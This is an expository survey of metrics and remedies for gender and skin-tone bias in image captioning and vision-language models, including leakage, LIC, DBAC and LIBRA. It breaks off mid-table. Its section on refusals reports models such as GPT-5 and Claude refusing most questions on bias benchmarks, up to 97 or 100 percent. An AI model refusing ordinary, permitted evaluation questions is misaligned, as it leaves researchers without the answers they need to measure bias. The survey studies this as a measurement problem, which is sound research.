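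The Equalizer's caption is an improvement under the gender error rate, which Xiang and colleagues still used in 2026, because that metric covers only the gendered word. Leaving that word out wouldn't solve the problem either, since "a person in a bikini" would still suggest a woman.

Some links between gender and wording are accurate. If women hold most of the umbrellas in a set of pictures, good captions will mention umbrellas mostly with women. Researchers therefore look for bias amplification, in which a model's output links a group to words or objects more strongly than its training data do.

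### Counting what goes with whom

The earliest measure compares simple counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, applied it to models that label pictures rather than caption them. One of their datasets, imSitu, records the activity in each picture and who is doing it. For an activity or object o and a gender g, the bias score is:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

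Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which o and g occur together. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the pictures that the trained model labelled as cooking. Women's score for cooking therefore rose from 0.67 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.17.

To get an overall figure, the researchers took the gender with the higher training score for each activity or object and averaged the changes:

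amplification = average of [b(o, g) in the model's output − b(o, g) in the training data]

The average amplification was 0.050 for activities in imSitu and 0.036 for objects in COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but some changes were large. For example, men made up 40% of the people serving in the training data but 12% in the model's output.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed adjusting the model's answers across the whole test set until the gender ratio for each activity or object is close to the training ratio. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

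### Does gender affect the words, or do the words affect gender?

Wang and Russakovsky found that the 2017 measure can get the direction of a bias wrong because it doesn't account for COCO's surplus of men. Men are in about 71% of the pictures overall but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens appear with women more often than expected. The measure links ovens to men anyway, because most of the pictures with an oven include men. When a model linked ovens to women even more strongly, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

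The measure also combines two different faults. A model may see a woman and wrongly add a handbag, or see a handbag and wrongly conclude that its owner is a woman. Later researchers call these gender-to-context and context-to-gender bias. Wang and Russakovsky measure them separately by comparing the model's output with the true labels. For a gender a and an object t, the change Δ is:

gender to context: Δ = P(model names t | a is pictured) − P(t is pictured | a is pictured)

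context to gender: Δ = P(model says a | t is pictured) − P(a is pictured | t is pictured)

If a and t occur together more often in the training data than they would by chance, Δ keeps its sign. If they occur together less often, the metric reverses the sign, because a further drop also strengthens the bias. The final score is the average over all pairs of genders and objects.

Keyboards show why errors in predicting gender should be measured separately from errors in predicting objects. Men appeared in 70% of COCO's training pictures with keyboards, but the model predicted a man in 83% of the pictures where it predicted a keyboard. Although it predicted keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men, it predicted "man" in 78% of pictures with keyboards instead of 70%. The fault was therefore in the gender prediction, and retraining the model to recognise keyboards would not have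 fixed it.

Much of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured in COCO came from the model's general tendency to overpredict "man". It predicted a man in 75.6% of pictures, although the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off for that prediction so that the totals matched, the amplification score they calculated fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' 2017 remedy had reduced it only to 0.021.

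Any measure of amplification uses existing data as its baseline. A model that exactly reproduces a stereotype in its training captions scores zero, so a low score doesn't mean its captions are fair.

### Guessing gender from the output

Counting pairs can miss bias in combinations. A handbag, a kitchen and a child may each be weak evidence of a woman but strong evidence together. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, addressed this with leakage, which measures how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the labels on a picture:

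leakage = number of correct guesses / number of pictures

The researchers tested the classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random would score 50%. Amplification is the leakage from a model's output minus the leakage from the correct labels. Because a model's random mistakes can hide gender, the researchers first added random errors to the correct labels until those labels were as inaccurate as the model's output.

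For COCO, the correct object labels revealed gender 67.7% of the time, or 60.5% with the added errors. The output of a model that had not learned to predict gender revealed it 70.5% of the time, an amplification of about 10 points over the labels with errors.

The researchers then removed pictures until each object appeared equally often with women and men. Leakage from the correct labels fell to 53.2%, close to chance. But leakage from the model trained on the balanced pictures was still 63.2%, so amplification stayed at about 10 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models use features nobody has labelled. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, for instance, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women, so the model will then predict cooking more often for women.

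The comparison probably overstates amplification because the classifiers received the model's numerical scores for each object but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels. A score can indicate that a handbag is fairly likely, which gives a classifier more information than a plain "no".

### Leakage in captions

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) adapted leakage to whole sentences in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*. Earlier classifiers guessed skin tone from captions of matched pictures, which could show that the captions differed but not how much of the difference a model had added. Their metric, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), compares a model's captions with human ones in four steps.

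1. A program masks gendered words, so "a woman in a white dress" becomes "a [gender] in a white dress".
2. It also replaces any word in the human captions that the model never uses with a marker for an unknown word. People have larger vocabularies, and this makes the two sets more alike.
3. One classifier learns to guess gender from the human captions, and another learns to do so from the model's captions.
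4. Each set of captions receives a score that combines the classifier's accuracy with its confidence.

The score adds up the classifier's confidence in each correct guess, counts wrong guesses as zero, and divides by the number of captions:

score = (sum of confidence in correct guesses) / (number of captions)

LIC = score of the model's captions − score of the human captions

Suppose there are ten human captions and ten model captions. The classifier for the human captions predicts gender correctly for six, with a confidence of 0.7 each time, and scores 6 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.42. The classifier for the model captions predicts gender correctly for eight, with a confidence of 0.75 each time, and scores 0.60. LIC is the difference, 0.18, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and report as 18. A positive value means that the model's wording reveals gender more than human wording does.

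If captions contain no clues about gender, an ideal classifier gives each gender a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, for a score of 25 (0.5 × 0.5 × 100).

#### Results for nine systems

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia tested nine systems on COCO pictures. They measured skin-tone bias in the same way but without masking words, because captions seldom mention race. NIC is the Show and Tell system from 2014, and NIC+ is a version with extra training on pictures of men and women.

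| System | Gender error rate (%) | LIC, gender | LIC, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| SAT | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| FC | 10.1 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Att2in | 4.1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| UpDn | 3.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

OSCAR made the fewest gender errors but had the second-highest LIC for gender. Choosing the right gendered word evidently doesn't make the rest of the caption less stereotyped.

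The Equalizer reduced NIC+'s gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of all. Hirota and colleagues suggest that pushing the system to get gender right makes it add words strongly associated with that gender, even when the picture doesn't support them. The reversal is among the most reliable findings in this research because LIC also rose with two other sentence encoders, the networks that turn a caption into numbers for the classifier. It rose from 1.8 to 7.3 with one and from 5.4 to 8.6 with the other.

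The broader conclusion that every system amplifies gender bias is less certain. When the encoder was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a widely used language model, LIC was −0.8 for NIC and 0.3 for SAT.

The evidence on skin tone is even weaker. The human captions scored about 27, barely above the 25 expected without clues, and the models' captions averaged 33.7. All nine systems had a positive LIC, but they were all tested on the same 220 pictures, so the nine results aren't independent. The differences between systems are too small to support a ranking.

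#### Is the language model to blame?

The researchers then hid parts of the pictures to find out where gender bias came from. The table shows the models' caption scores before the human score is subtracted.

| What they hid | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The object most closely linked to gender | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

Hiding the person lowered the scores much more than hiding the object did. With both hidden, the scores were still well above 25, and Hirota and colleagues conclude that the language model produces much of the bias.

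That conclusion doesn't follow. A language model working without visual clues could write stereotyped captions, but its stereotypes would match the hidden person's gender only by chance. To reveal the person's actual gender, a caption has to draw on something still visible in the picture, such as the other objects and the setting. The language model may then strengthen those clues.

Classifiers can also be too confident. One that guesses at random with an average confidence of 0.75 scores 37.5, which is about the score for SAT's captions when both the person and the object are hidden. The distance from 25 is therefore a poor measure of how much bias remains.

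### Editing the finished caption

The Equalizer's failure led Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) to design a remedy for both directions of bias. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* introduced LIBRA, a separate model that edits captions another system has written. LIBRA works with any captioning system and requires no changes to it.

LIBRA learns from human captions that have deliberately been made more biased. To create gender-to-context bias, the language model T5 replaces some of a caption's words, and a program keeps the result only if it makes the person's gender easier to guess. To add context-to-gender bias, the program looks for altered captions that a classifier associates with the wrong gender. If the wording about a woman makes the classifier guess "man", the program changes "woman" to "man", so the caption gets her gender wrong in a way that fits the stereotype.

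LIBRA then receives the picture and the biased caption, with a fifth of the words masked, and learns to restore the original human caption. Masking forces it to use the picture instead of copying the text. In one example, it changed "suit" to "jacket" in a caption of a man who wasn't wearing a suit; in COCO's training captions, 82% of the suits appear with men.

The researchers applied LIBRA to nine systems. LIC fell for all of them, and gender errors fell for seven. The table gives the results for five of the nine.

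| System | LIC before | LIC after | Gender errors before (%) | Gender errors after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 | −0.3 | 23.6 | 5.7 |
| UpDn | 4.7 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| OSCAR | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ClipCap | 1.1 | −1.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| GRIT | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

In a direct comparison on NIC+, the Equalizer reduced gender errors from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8. LIBRA reduced errors to 5.1% and LIC to 0.4. These LIC values can't be compared with those from 2022, when NIC+ scored 7.2.

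LIBRA increased errors for OSCAR and GRIT, the two systems that had made the fewest. Hirota and colleagues found that many of OSCAR's new errors involved people whose gender was hard to see. In one such picture, OSCAR had called a skateboarder "a man", which matched the label, and LIBRA changed this to "a girl". OSCAR had probably guessed the gender from the skateboard, and LIBRA replaced that guess with another. "A person" would have been a better caption.

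Part of LIBRA's benefit comes simply from rewriting captions. A version trained on captions with random changes instead of biased ones reduced UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, while LIBRA reduced it to 1.5. For OSCAR, the random version lowered LIC only from 2.4 to 2.0, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.3.

#### Did the captions get worse?

Scores that compare captions with human-written ones generally fell for the stronger systems. OSCAR's CIDEr score, for example, dropped from 119.8 to 113.1. The researchers argue that systems get higher scores by copying people's stereotyped wording. In one caption of a man in front of a truck, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing", a word annotators use mostly for women. The change lowered the caption's score on BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of words, from 79.6 to 47.5.

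The example supports their point about the scores, but the less gender-typical word doesn't clearly make a better caption. "Posing" implies that the man has arranged himself for the camera, while "standing" describes only what is visible.

The researchers also cite CLIPScore, which doesn't use human captions, as evidence of quality. OSCAR's score barely changed after editing, from 75.8 to 75.7. However, *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) notes earlier evidence that CLIPScore may reward gendered language even when it is inappropriate. Asking people to compare the captions before and after editing would be a better test.

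### A metric with a direction

Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, object to LIC because it can't show which way the bias runs. If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife", it may have added the knife because it saw a woman, or assumed the person was a woman because it saw a knife. Correcting the first fault takes more training pictures of women with other objects, while correcting the second takes more pictures of men with knives.

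They also object to how LIC treats words that the model never uses. Suppose one human caption mentions changing a tire and another mentions changing a diaper, but the model never uses "tire" or "diaper". LIC replaces both words with the same marker, which removes a strong clue to gender. This makes the human captions look less biased and the model look worse by comparison. Replacing each missing word with the closest one in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire", raised the measured bias of the human captions by 4% to 6% on average.

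#### How DBAC works

Their alternative is called Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning, or DBAC. To measure gender-to-context bias, it masks the gendered words and trains classifiers to guess gender, much as LIC does. It then multiplies each classifier's accuracy Q by the frequency of the object word t in that set of captions and divides by the frequency of the gender a in the pictures:

ω = Q · P(t) / P(a)

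The aim is to estimate how often the captions mention the object when a person of that gender is pictured. With ω calculated separately for the model's captions and the human ones, the final score is:

DBAC = (ω for the model − ω for humans) / (ω for the model + ω for humans)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model amplified the bias. For context-to-gender bias, DBAC instead masks the object words and trains classifiers to predict the object.

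Nair and colleagues tested the context-to-gender score by covering more and more of the people in COCO pictures, so that the captioning model BLIP had to rely more on the surroundings to choose a gender. DBAC, multiplied by 100, rose from 10 to 33, while LIC showed no consistent trend. LIC couldn't have detected the change directly because it masks the gendered words that the surroundings were influencing.

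DBAC was also less sensitive to the choice of encoder. For gender, its scores varied 84% less than LIC's across six encoders trained from scratch and 70% less across four pre-trained ones. These figures probably exaggerate the advantage because they measure variation relative to each metric's average score, and LIC scores are often close to zero, which makes small changes look large.

#### What DBAC found

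Nair and colleagues applied DBAC to 13 captioning models. The context-to-gender score was positive for eight of them, including BLIP, OSCAR and NIC. The gender-to-context score was negative for all 13. They conclude that the models made the link from gender to objects fairer than in human captions. This conclusion seems to contradict the LIC results.

The formula may explain the negative scores. Suppose classifiers guess gender correctly from 60% of the human captions and 80% of the model's. The word "guitar" appears in 10% of the human captions and 5% of the model's, and half the people are women. Then ω is 0.6 × 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.12 for the human captions and 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the model's, so DBAC is −0.20. Gender is easier to guess from the model's captions, but they score as less biased because they mention guitars less often.

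Word frequency must have affected most of the published scores in this way. A classifier that guesses between two genders is right at least about half the time, so its accuracy can't fall by more than half. If people and models mentioned objects equally often, the lowest possible score would be (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1), or about −33 when multiplied by 100. Eleven of the 13 models scored below that, and LLaVA scored −76. These scores therefore don't show that the models describe women and men more fairly than people do.

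Comparisons between similar systems are more useful. The gender-to-context score was −44 for NIC and −9 for the Equalizer, while the context-to-gender score was 27 for NIC and 26 for the Equalizer. This fits the pattern found with LIC, where the Equalizer reduced one bias but increased the other.

### Longer captions, more clues

Since about 2023, developers have used language models to lengthen the captions in training sets, because detailed captions improve vision-language models. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares COCO's human captions with three kinds of enriched captions for the same pictures. ShareGPT4V captions come from GPT-4 with vision. FuseCap uses ChatGPT to combine the original caption with details from several vision models, and CapsFusion uses ChatGPT to combine the original with a caption by BLIP.

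The researchers then trained a copy of BLIP on each set and measured LIC in the captions it wrote for new pictures.

| Training captions | Average length (tokens) | LIC of the captions | LIC of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

LIC compares captions with human ones. COCO's score of 0 comes from comparing the human captions with themselves, so it doesn't mean that they are free of bias.

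The models largely reproduced the bias of their training captions. Three of them also increased it, while the model trained on ShareGPT4V had a lower LIC than its training captions. Every model made more gender errors than its training captions. For example, ShareGPT4V's captions had the wrong gender 2.5% of the time, and the model trained on them was wrong 3.4% of the time.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias. LIC rose almost exactly in line with the share of visible objects that the captions mentioned, but this result comes from only four sets of captions.

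Some of the increase may also come from accurate detail. A 166-token caption can mention a person's earrings, shoes, beard and jacket, all of which a classifier can use to guess gender. If these are in the picture, the caption may reveal gender without stereotyping. Length doesn't fully explain the increase, however, because FuseCap's captions are less than a quarter as long as ShareGPT4V's but have nearly as high a LIC. Checking whether the revealing details were visible would help separate accurate description from stereotype.

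The study also found that captions mentioned the same types of object at different rates when they appeared with men and with women. Across object types, the gap averaged 7.0 percentage points in COCO's captions and 24.9 in ShareGPT4V's. These gaps don't always follow a stereotype. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags much more often when they appeared with men, perhaps because a man with a handbag is more noteworthy.

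Enriched captions also mentioned more things that weren't there. About 21% of ShareGPT4V's captions named at least one COCO object missing from the picture. The researchers recommend human review of enriched captions before training on them.

Rankings based on quality alone can hide these problems. *LOTUS* (Hirota, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a leaderboard for detailed captioning that evaluates gender bias and hallucination as well as caption quality. It also considers users' preferences, which matters because a longer description may suit one reader but carry unnecessary risks for another.

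### Training on generated pictures

AI-generated pictures are now common on the web, so future captioning systems will probably learn from some of them. If those systems pick up the image generators' stereotypes, the stereotypes could grow stronger with each generation of models. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) tested one step of this process.

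They used Stable Diffusion to generate new pictures from COCO's human captions, then replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real training pictures with them. They trained two captioning systems on each mixture and tested them on real photographs.

| Generated pictures | ClipCap: LIC, gender | ClipCap: LIC, skin tone | Transformer: LIC, gender | Transformer: LIC, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
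| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Gender bias showed no clear trend in either system. Transformer's LIC doubled when a fifth of the pictures were generated, but fell below its original level when all of them were. Skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in ClipCap but ended at its original level in Transformer. A two-point increase in one system is weak evidence, because skin-tone scores in the 2022 study often varied by about that much when the researchers retrained the same classifier.

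Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a consistent effect. COCO is already unbalanced in many of the same ways as Stable Diffusion's output, so replacing its pictures with generated ones may change little. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in images of several people, which may have kept the systems from learning some links with gender or age. Newer generators produce clearer faces, so any such protection may not last.

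The experiment changed only the pictures and kept the human captions. Machines increasingly write the text on the web as well, and the results for enriched captions suggest that this could affect bias more than changing the pictures did.

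## Why bias in captions is hard to measure

To find out whether captions treat women and men differently, researchers have to know who is in each picture, compare pictures that are otherwise alike, and get an answer from the model for both groups. A failure at any of these steps can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### What a gender label records

Earlier researchers had taken gender labels for people in COCO images from the captions. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, annotators confirmed only 66.3% of these labels. They contradicted 1.4%, and the other 32.3% were for images without one reliable gender. The annotators could assign a gender to 10,780 images, but the captions supplied the right one for only 3,591. Using a longer list of gendered words, or requiring several captions to agree, improved the match, but every version was still inaccurate or incomplete.

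Outright contradictions are rare, so the 32.3% is the bigger problem. If a caption writer guessed "man" for a distant skier, the label is "man" too. A system that makes the same guess counts as correct, while one that writes "person" counts only as neutral, so a test built on such labels rewards guessing.

Labels from annotators avoid this, but they record only perceived gender, and COCO's have no category for non-binary people. If a caption misgenders someone as a "woman" and the annotators also chose "female", the gender error rate counts the caption as correct. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), which introduced a large set of generated pictures, acknowledges that perceived gender may also vary between annotators.

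Race raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues used skin colour as a stand-in because it is visible, but they acknowledge that it misses differences in racial identity. Their annotators reached no consensus on skin type for 15.4% of the people, or for 13.9% with only two categories, lighter and darker.

Annotators contradicted one another about gender most often for children, people with hidden faces, and people whose features went against a stereotype, such as women with short hair. Only 2.2% of people had no consensus gender label, but a study that drops them excludes some of the people a captioning system is most likely to misdescribe.

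#### How wrong labels create a gap

Labelling errors can make a fair system look biased when one group is larger, even if the error rate is the same for both groups. This can happen, for example, when a test set has 250 women and 750 men and annotators mislabel 4% of each group.

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 240 | 10 |
| Men | 30 | 720 |

A system that gets everyone's gender right will write "man" for 30 of the 270 people labelled as women, an apparent error rate of 11.1%, and "woman" for 10 of the 730 labelled as men, or 1.4%. Then sampling equal numbers from the two labelled groups doesn't remove this difference, because one in nine of the people labelled as women is still a man. Current models show only small gaps on clear COCO pictures of one person, which suggests that labelling errors are uncommon there, but they could matter more in harder pictures.

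Wrong group labels make differences in how captions describe people look smaller, which is the opposite of their effect on comparisons of errors. If a tenth of the people in each of two equal groups are mislabeled, some of the captions counted for each group describe people from the other. A true difference of 20 percentage points in how often captions mention hair would then appear as 16.

#### In defence of perceived labels

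Among the annotators of COCO, 77.1% identified as white and 63.2% as male. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this imbalance affected the labels by comparing pairs of workers who had judged the same person. On skin type, workers of the same race differed by an average of 0.870 and workers of different races by 0.857. On gender, the averages were 0.109 and 0.112. Different workers would therefore probably have produced similar labels. However, individual skin type labels are still imprecise, because a difference of 0.87 is nearly a whole step on the six-point scale.

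Researchers also have a good reason to use perceived labels on purpose. A captioning system has only the picture, so if its captions focus on looks when a person appears to be a woman, perceived gender is the characteristic that matters. An onlooker's label is usually enough to measure whether captions mention some groups' hair more than others', but judging whether "woman" is true of someone requires that person's self-reported pronouns.

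### Different groups, different pictures

In text, a researcher can change "the woman is shopping" to "the man is shopping" without changing anything else. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out that photographs allow no such simple swap. It gives an example in which the background affects a model's prediction more than the person's gender does. Photographs of women and men also tend to show different scenes.

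In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how much pictures of women and pictures of men differ. They define a "gender artifact" as any visual cue that correlates with gender labels, that a classifier can learn, and that a person can interpret. They trained classifiers to tell pictures of women from pictures of men while hiding more and more of each picture. The scores are AUCs, where random guessing gives 50.

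| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4 |
| Person on a black background | 92.7 |
| Surroundings, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 |
| List of the objects present | 75.4 |
| Person's silhouette | 74.8 |
| Surroundings, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| Size and position of a rectangle around the person | 58.0 |
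| Average colour of the picture | 58.0 |

The last row is based on only three numbers per picture, the average red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues suggest that this works because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. People labelled female filled 18% of the image on average, and people labelled male filled 13%. Poses that the classifier associated with men often showed someone playing a sport or jumping, while those it associated with women more often showed someone standing still.

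Even an accurate caption can reveal gender, so LIC subtracts the score of human captions for the same pictures. However, its results depend on the text encoder.

One weakness of the COCO figures is that Meister and colleagues took the gender labels from captions. If caption writers guessed "man" from a skateboard, the skateboard would predict the label even where the person's gender was unclear. In OpenImages, where annotators had labelled the people directly, a classifier given pictures with a rectangle over the person scored only 63.1. But a classifier given the whole picture also scored lower than on COCO, at 81.2, so OpenImages may just be harder. A classifier trained on the surroundings in COCO still scored 60.7 on those in OpenImages, which suggests that the two collections share part of the pattern.

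#### Why not remove the cues?

Hiding a few telltale objects does not remove all the clues to gender in a picture. A classifier given only 10 randomly chosen types of object still predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0, and with 30 types it reached 66.8. Meister and colleagues also examined an earlier method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on people. This is partly because the background usually takes up more of the picture. But the method still erased a fifth of the background on average, and a captioning system needs those pixels to describe the scene.

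They conclude that trying to remove every cue is futile. They recommend reporting results separately for each group and building models that account for group differences, rather than models designed to ignore them. Separate reporting shows a gap between groups, but not whether it comes from the person or the surroundings.

### How much the surroundings change a bias score

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested whether the surroundings of people in photographs affect published measures of gender bias. They made small changes to four sets of photographs with gender labels, including PHASE and COCO with Zhao and colleagues' labels. They shifted the colours, altered the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurred the background, leaving the people visible. The changes almost never affected which gender human viewers saw.

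The researchers then put yes-or-no questions about personality, skills and jobs to vision-language models, using the questions that Girrbach and colleagues had written. Their bias score is:

YGap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

A second number gives the change in that score as a percentage of the original, with M for the score on the original pictures and M′ for the score on the altered ones:

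Δ = 100 × |(M − M′) / M|

Lightly blurring the background of COCO pictures changed the LLaVA-OneVision model's score by 166%, and blacking out 10% of the objects changed it by 31%. Changes in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the sets, usually moved the scores by less than 10%.

Those percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because the original scores were close to zero. LLaVA-OneVision's score moved by less than two percentage points, from −1.13 to −3.01. On the original pictures, every model's gap was under four points. The scores also appear to average positive and negative differences across all the questions, so a model that answers "yes" more often to "nurse" for women and to "carpenter" for men could score near zero because the two differences cancel.

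Hirota and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks often measure models' responses to the surroundings instead of gender bias. Their results give reason to distrust small differences. On one of the benchmarks, Qwen2-VL went from least to second most biased when objects were hidden, excluding a model whose score was too close to zero to analyse. But LLaVA-OneVision's gap between the groups widened when the background was blurred, so the surroundings had been hiding a difference rather than creating the false alarm people usually worry about.

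As a remedy, the researchers propose publishing Δ beside every bias score. In their example, a model with a score of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and 50%. They also suggest combining the two:

β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

The weight α sets how much stability counts. With α at 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the formula ranks the model that the researchers trust less as the better one. The ranking matches their judgment only if α is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately makes the weight unnecessary.

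These experiments used yes-or-no questions and image search, not captions. Captions probably depend on the surroundings even more, since describing the surroundings is part of the task.

### What counterfactual pictures solve, and what they add

Zhao and colleagues controlled for the surroundings by pairing similar photographs, which left 876 pictures. Researchers can avoid that loss by using counterfactual images, usually made by having an image generator redraw the same scene with a different person. If the kitchen, apron and pan are the same in both images, they can't be the reason one caption has "chef" and the other has "woman".

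However, image generators sometimes change the scene along with the person. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) includes examples in which the word "tattoo" produced a shirtless man and "old" produced a black-and-white photograph. An accurate mention of the man's bare chest would then count as bias about tattooed people.

One method starts with a real photograph and repaints only the visible skin, such as the face and hands, leaving clothes, hair and background unchanged. The repainting still adds make-up to women and beards to men, gives everyone in a group the same gender, and sometimes distorts the face of someone lying down. Occasionally it adds a camera for no clear reason.

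To see whether such pictures give the same results as real ones, the researchers measured how often CLIP recognised the person's gender.

| Pictures | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 |
| Real photographs with repainted skin | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 |
| Fully generated (*SocialCounterfactuals*) | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 |

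Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that testing on fully generated pictures greatly understates the bias. That is plausible, since CLIP recognised nearly everyone in them. Generators seem to draw women and men in an obvious form, so the pictures probably include too few hard cases to measure who gets misread in them.

The comparison treats the real photographs as the standard, but their 14-point gap may be partly due to the surroundings or to wrong labels. A counterfactual set that removed those influences should show a smaller gap, but so would an artificially easy test, and the table can't distinguish between the two. It helps to run the same captioning prompt on both real and generated pictures, as Howard and colleagues did for toxicity, because a gap that appears in both is harder to attribute to either kind of picture.

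### When the model declines to answer

Many bias tests use direct questions about a stranger's job or character, which newer models often refuse to answer. The NVIDIA study *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and had people check the answers. In SBBench, the model picks which of several people best fits a trait such as intelligence. ModScan has multiple-choice questions about personal attributes, VLA-gender is the question set from Girrbach and colleagues, and PAIRS contains the scenes with four versions of the same person. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

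| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 94 | 61 | 63 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 90 | 86 | 71 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 35 | 41 | 61 |

GPT-5 refused to answer 97% of the VLA-gender questions, leaving only about nine usable answers, far too few to compare women and men. The open models in the last three columns also refused often, so the problem isn't confined to commercial systems.

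The study counts "unsure" as a refusal, however, because it can't calculate a difference between groups from such answers. "Unsure" is the right answer to many of these questions, so the table records some correct answers as missing data. A model that answered "unsure" equally often for every group would have passed the test.

Refusals can also differ between groups. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models the same questions about pictures of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. Depending on the group, Qwen2-VL refused 35.4% to 50.8% of the questions and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49.1% to 64.7%. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 1.6% for any group. The gaps persisted with real photographs, but each group had only ten pictures, so one unusual picture could shift a group's rate by several points.

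A bias score that leaves out refusals can be distorted when a model refuses more often for one group than another. Suppose a model would give a stereotyped answer for 30 of 100 people in each of two groups, but a filter blocks 20 of those answers for the first group only. Then 12.5% of the first group's remaining answers are stereotyped (10 of 80), compared with 30% of the second group's. The first group seems to get better treatment, but a fifth of its members get no answer. Evaluations therefore need to report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score.

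#### A test that avoids refusals

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by not asking about the person in the picture. Their prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and then sets an unrelated task, which none of the models refused. The photographs come from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by perceived gender and race. A fair model may ignore the photograph or give a character in a story the user's apparent gender, but it should not base the character's job on the user's looks.

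The researchers gave the model three tasks. In one, the model wrote a short story about an imaginary person, and a language model then extracted the character's job, education, personality and family situation. In another, the model explained a term such as "entropy", and the language model judged which group's explanation was most technical, agreeing with human judges on 97 of 100 pairs. In the third, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers compared its accuracy for different users.

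They scored all three with total variation distance, which measures how far the observed shares of the groups are from equal shares. With P(i) as the share of group i and n as the number of groups:

TVD = ½ × (|P(1) − 1/n| + |P(2) − 1/n| + … + |P(n) − 1/n|)

The researchers then divide the result by 1 − 1/n, so that its maximum is 1, and multiply by 100. Suppose 100 stories have an engineer as the main character, 60 written for men and 40 for women. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and their distance from an even split is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 gives 0.2, for a score of 20. For story generation, they calculate a score for every job, trait and so on, and average them.

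The study tested 20 models. These are the scores for seven of them.

| Model | Story, gender | Story, race | Explanation, gender | Exam, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 16.80 | 3.59 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 19.50 | 4.91 | 1.10 |
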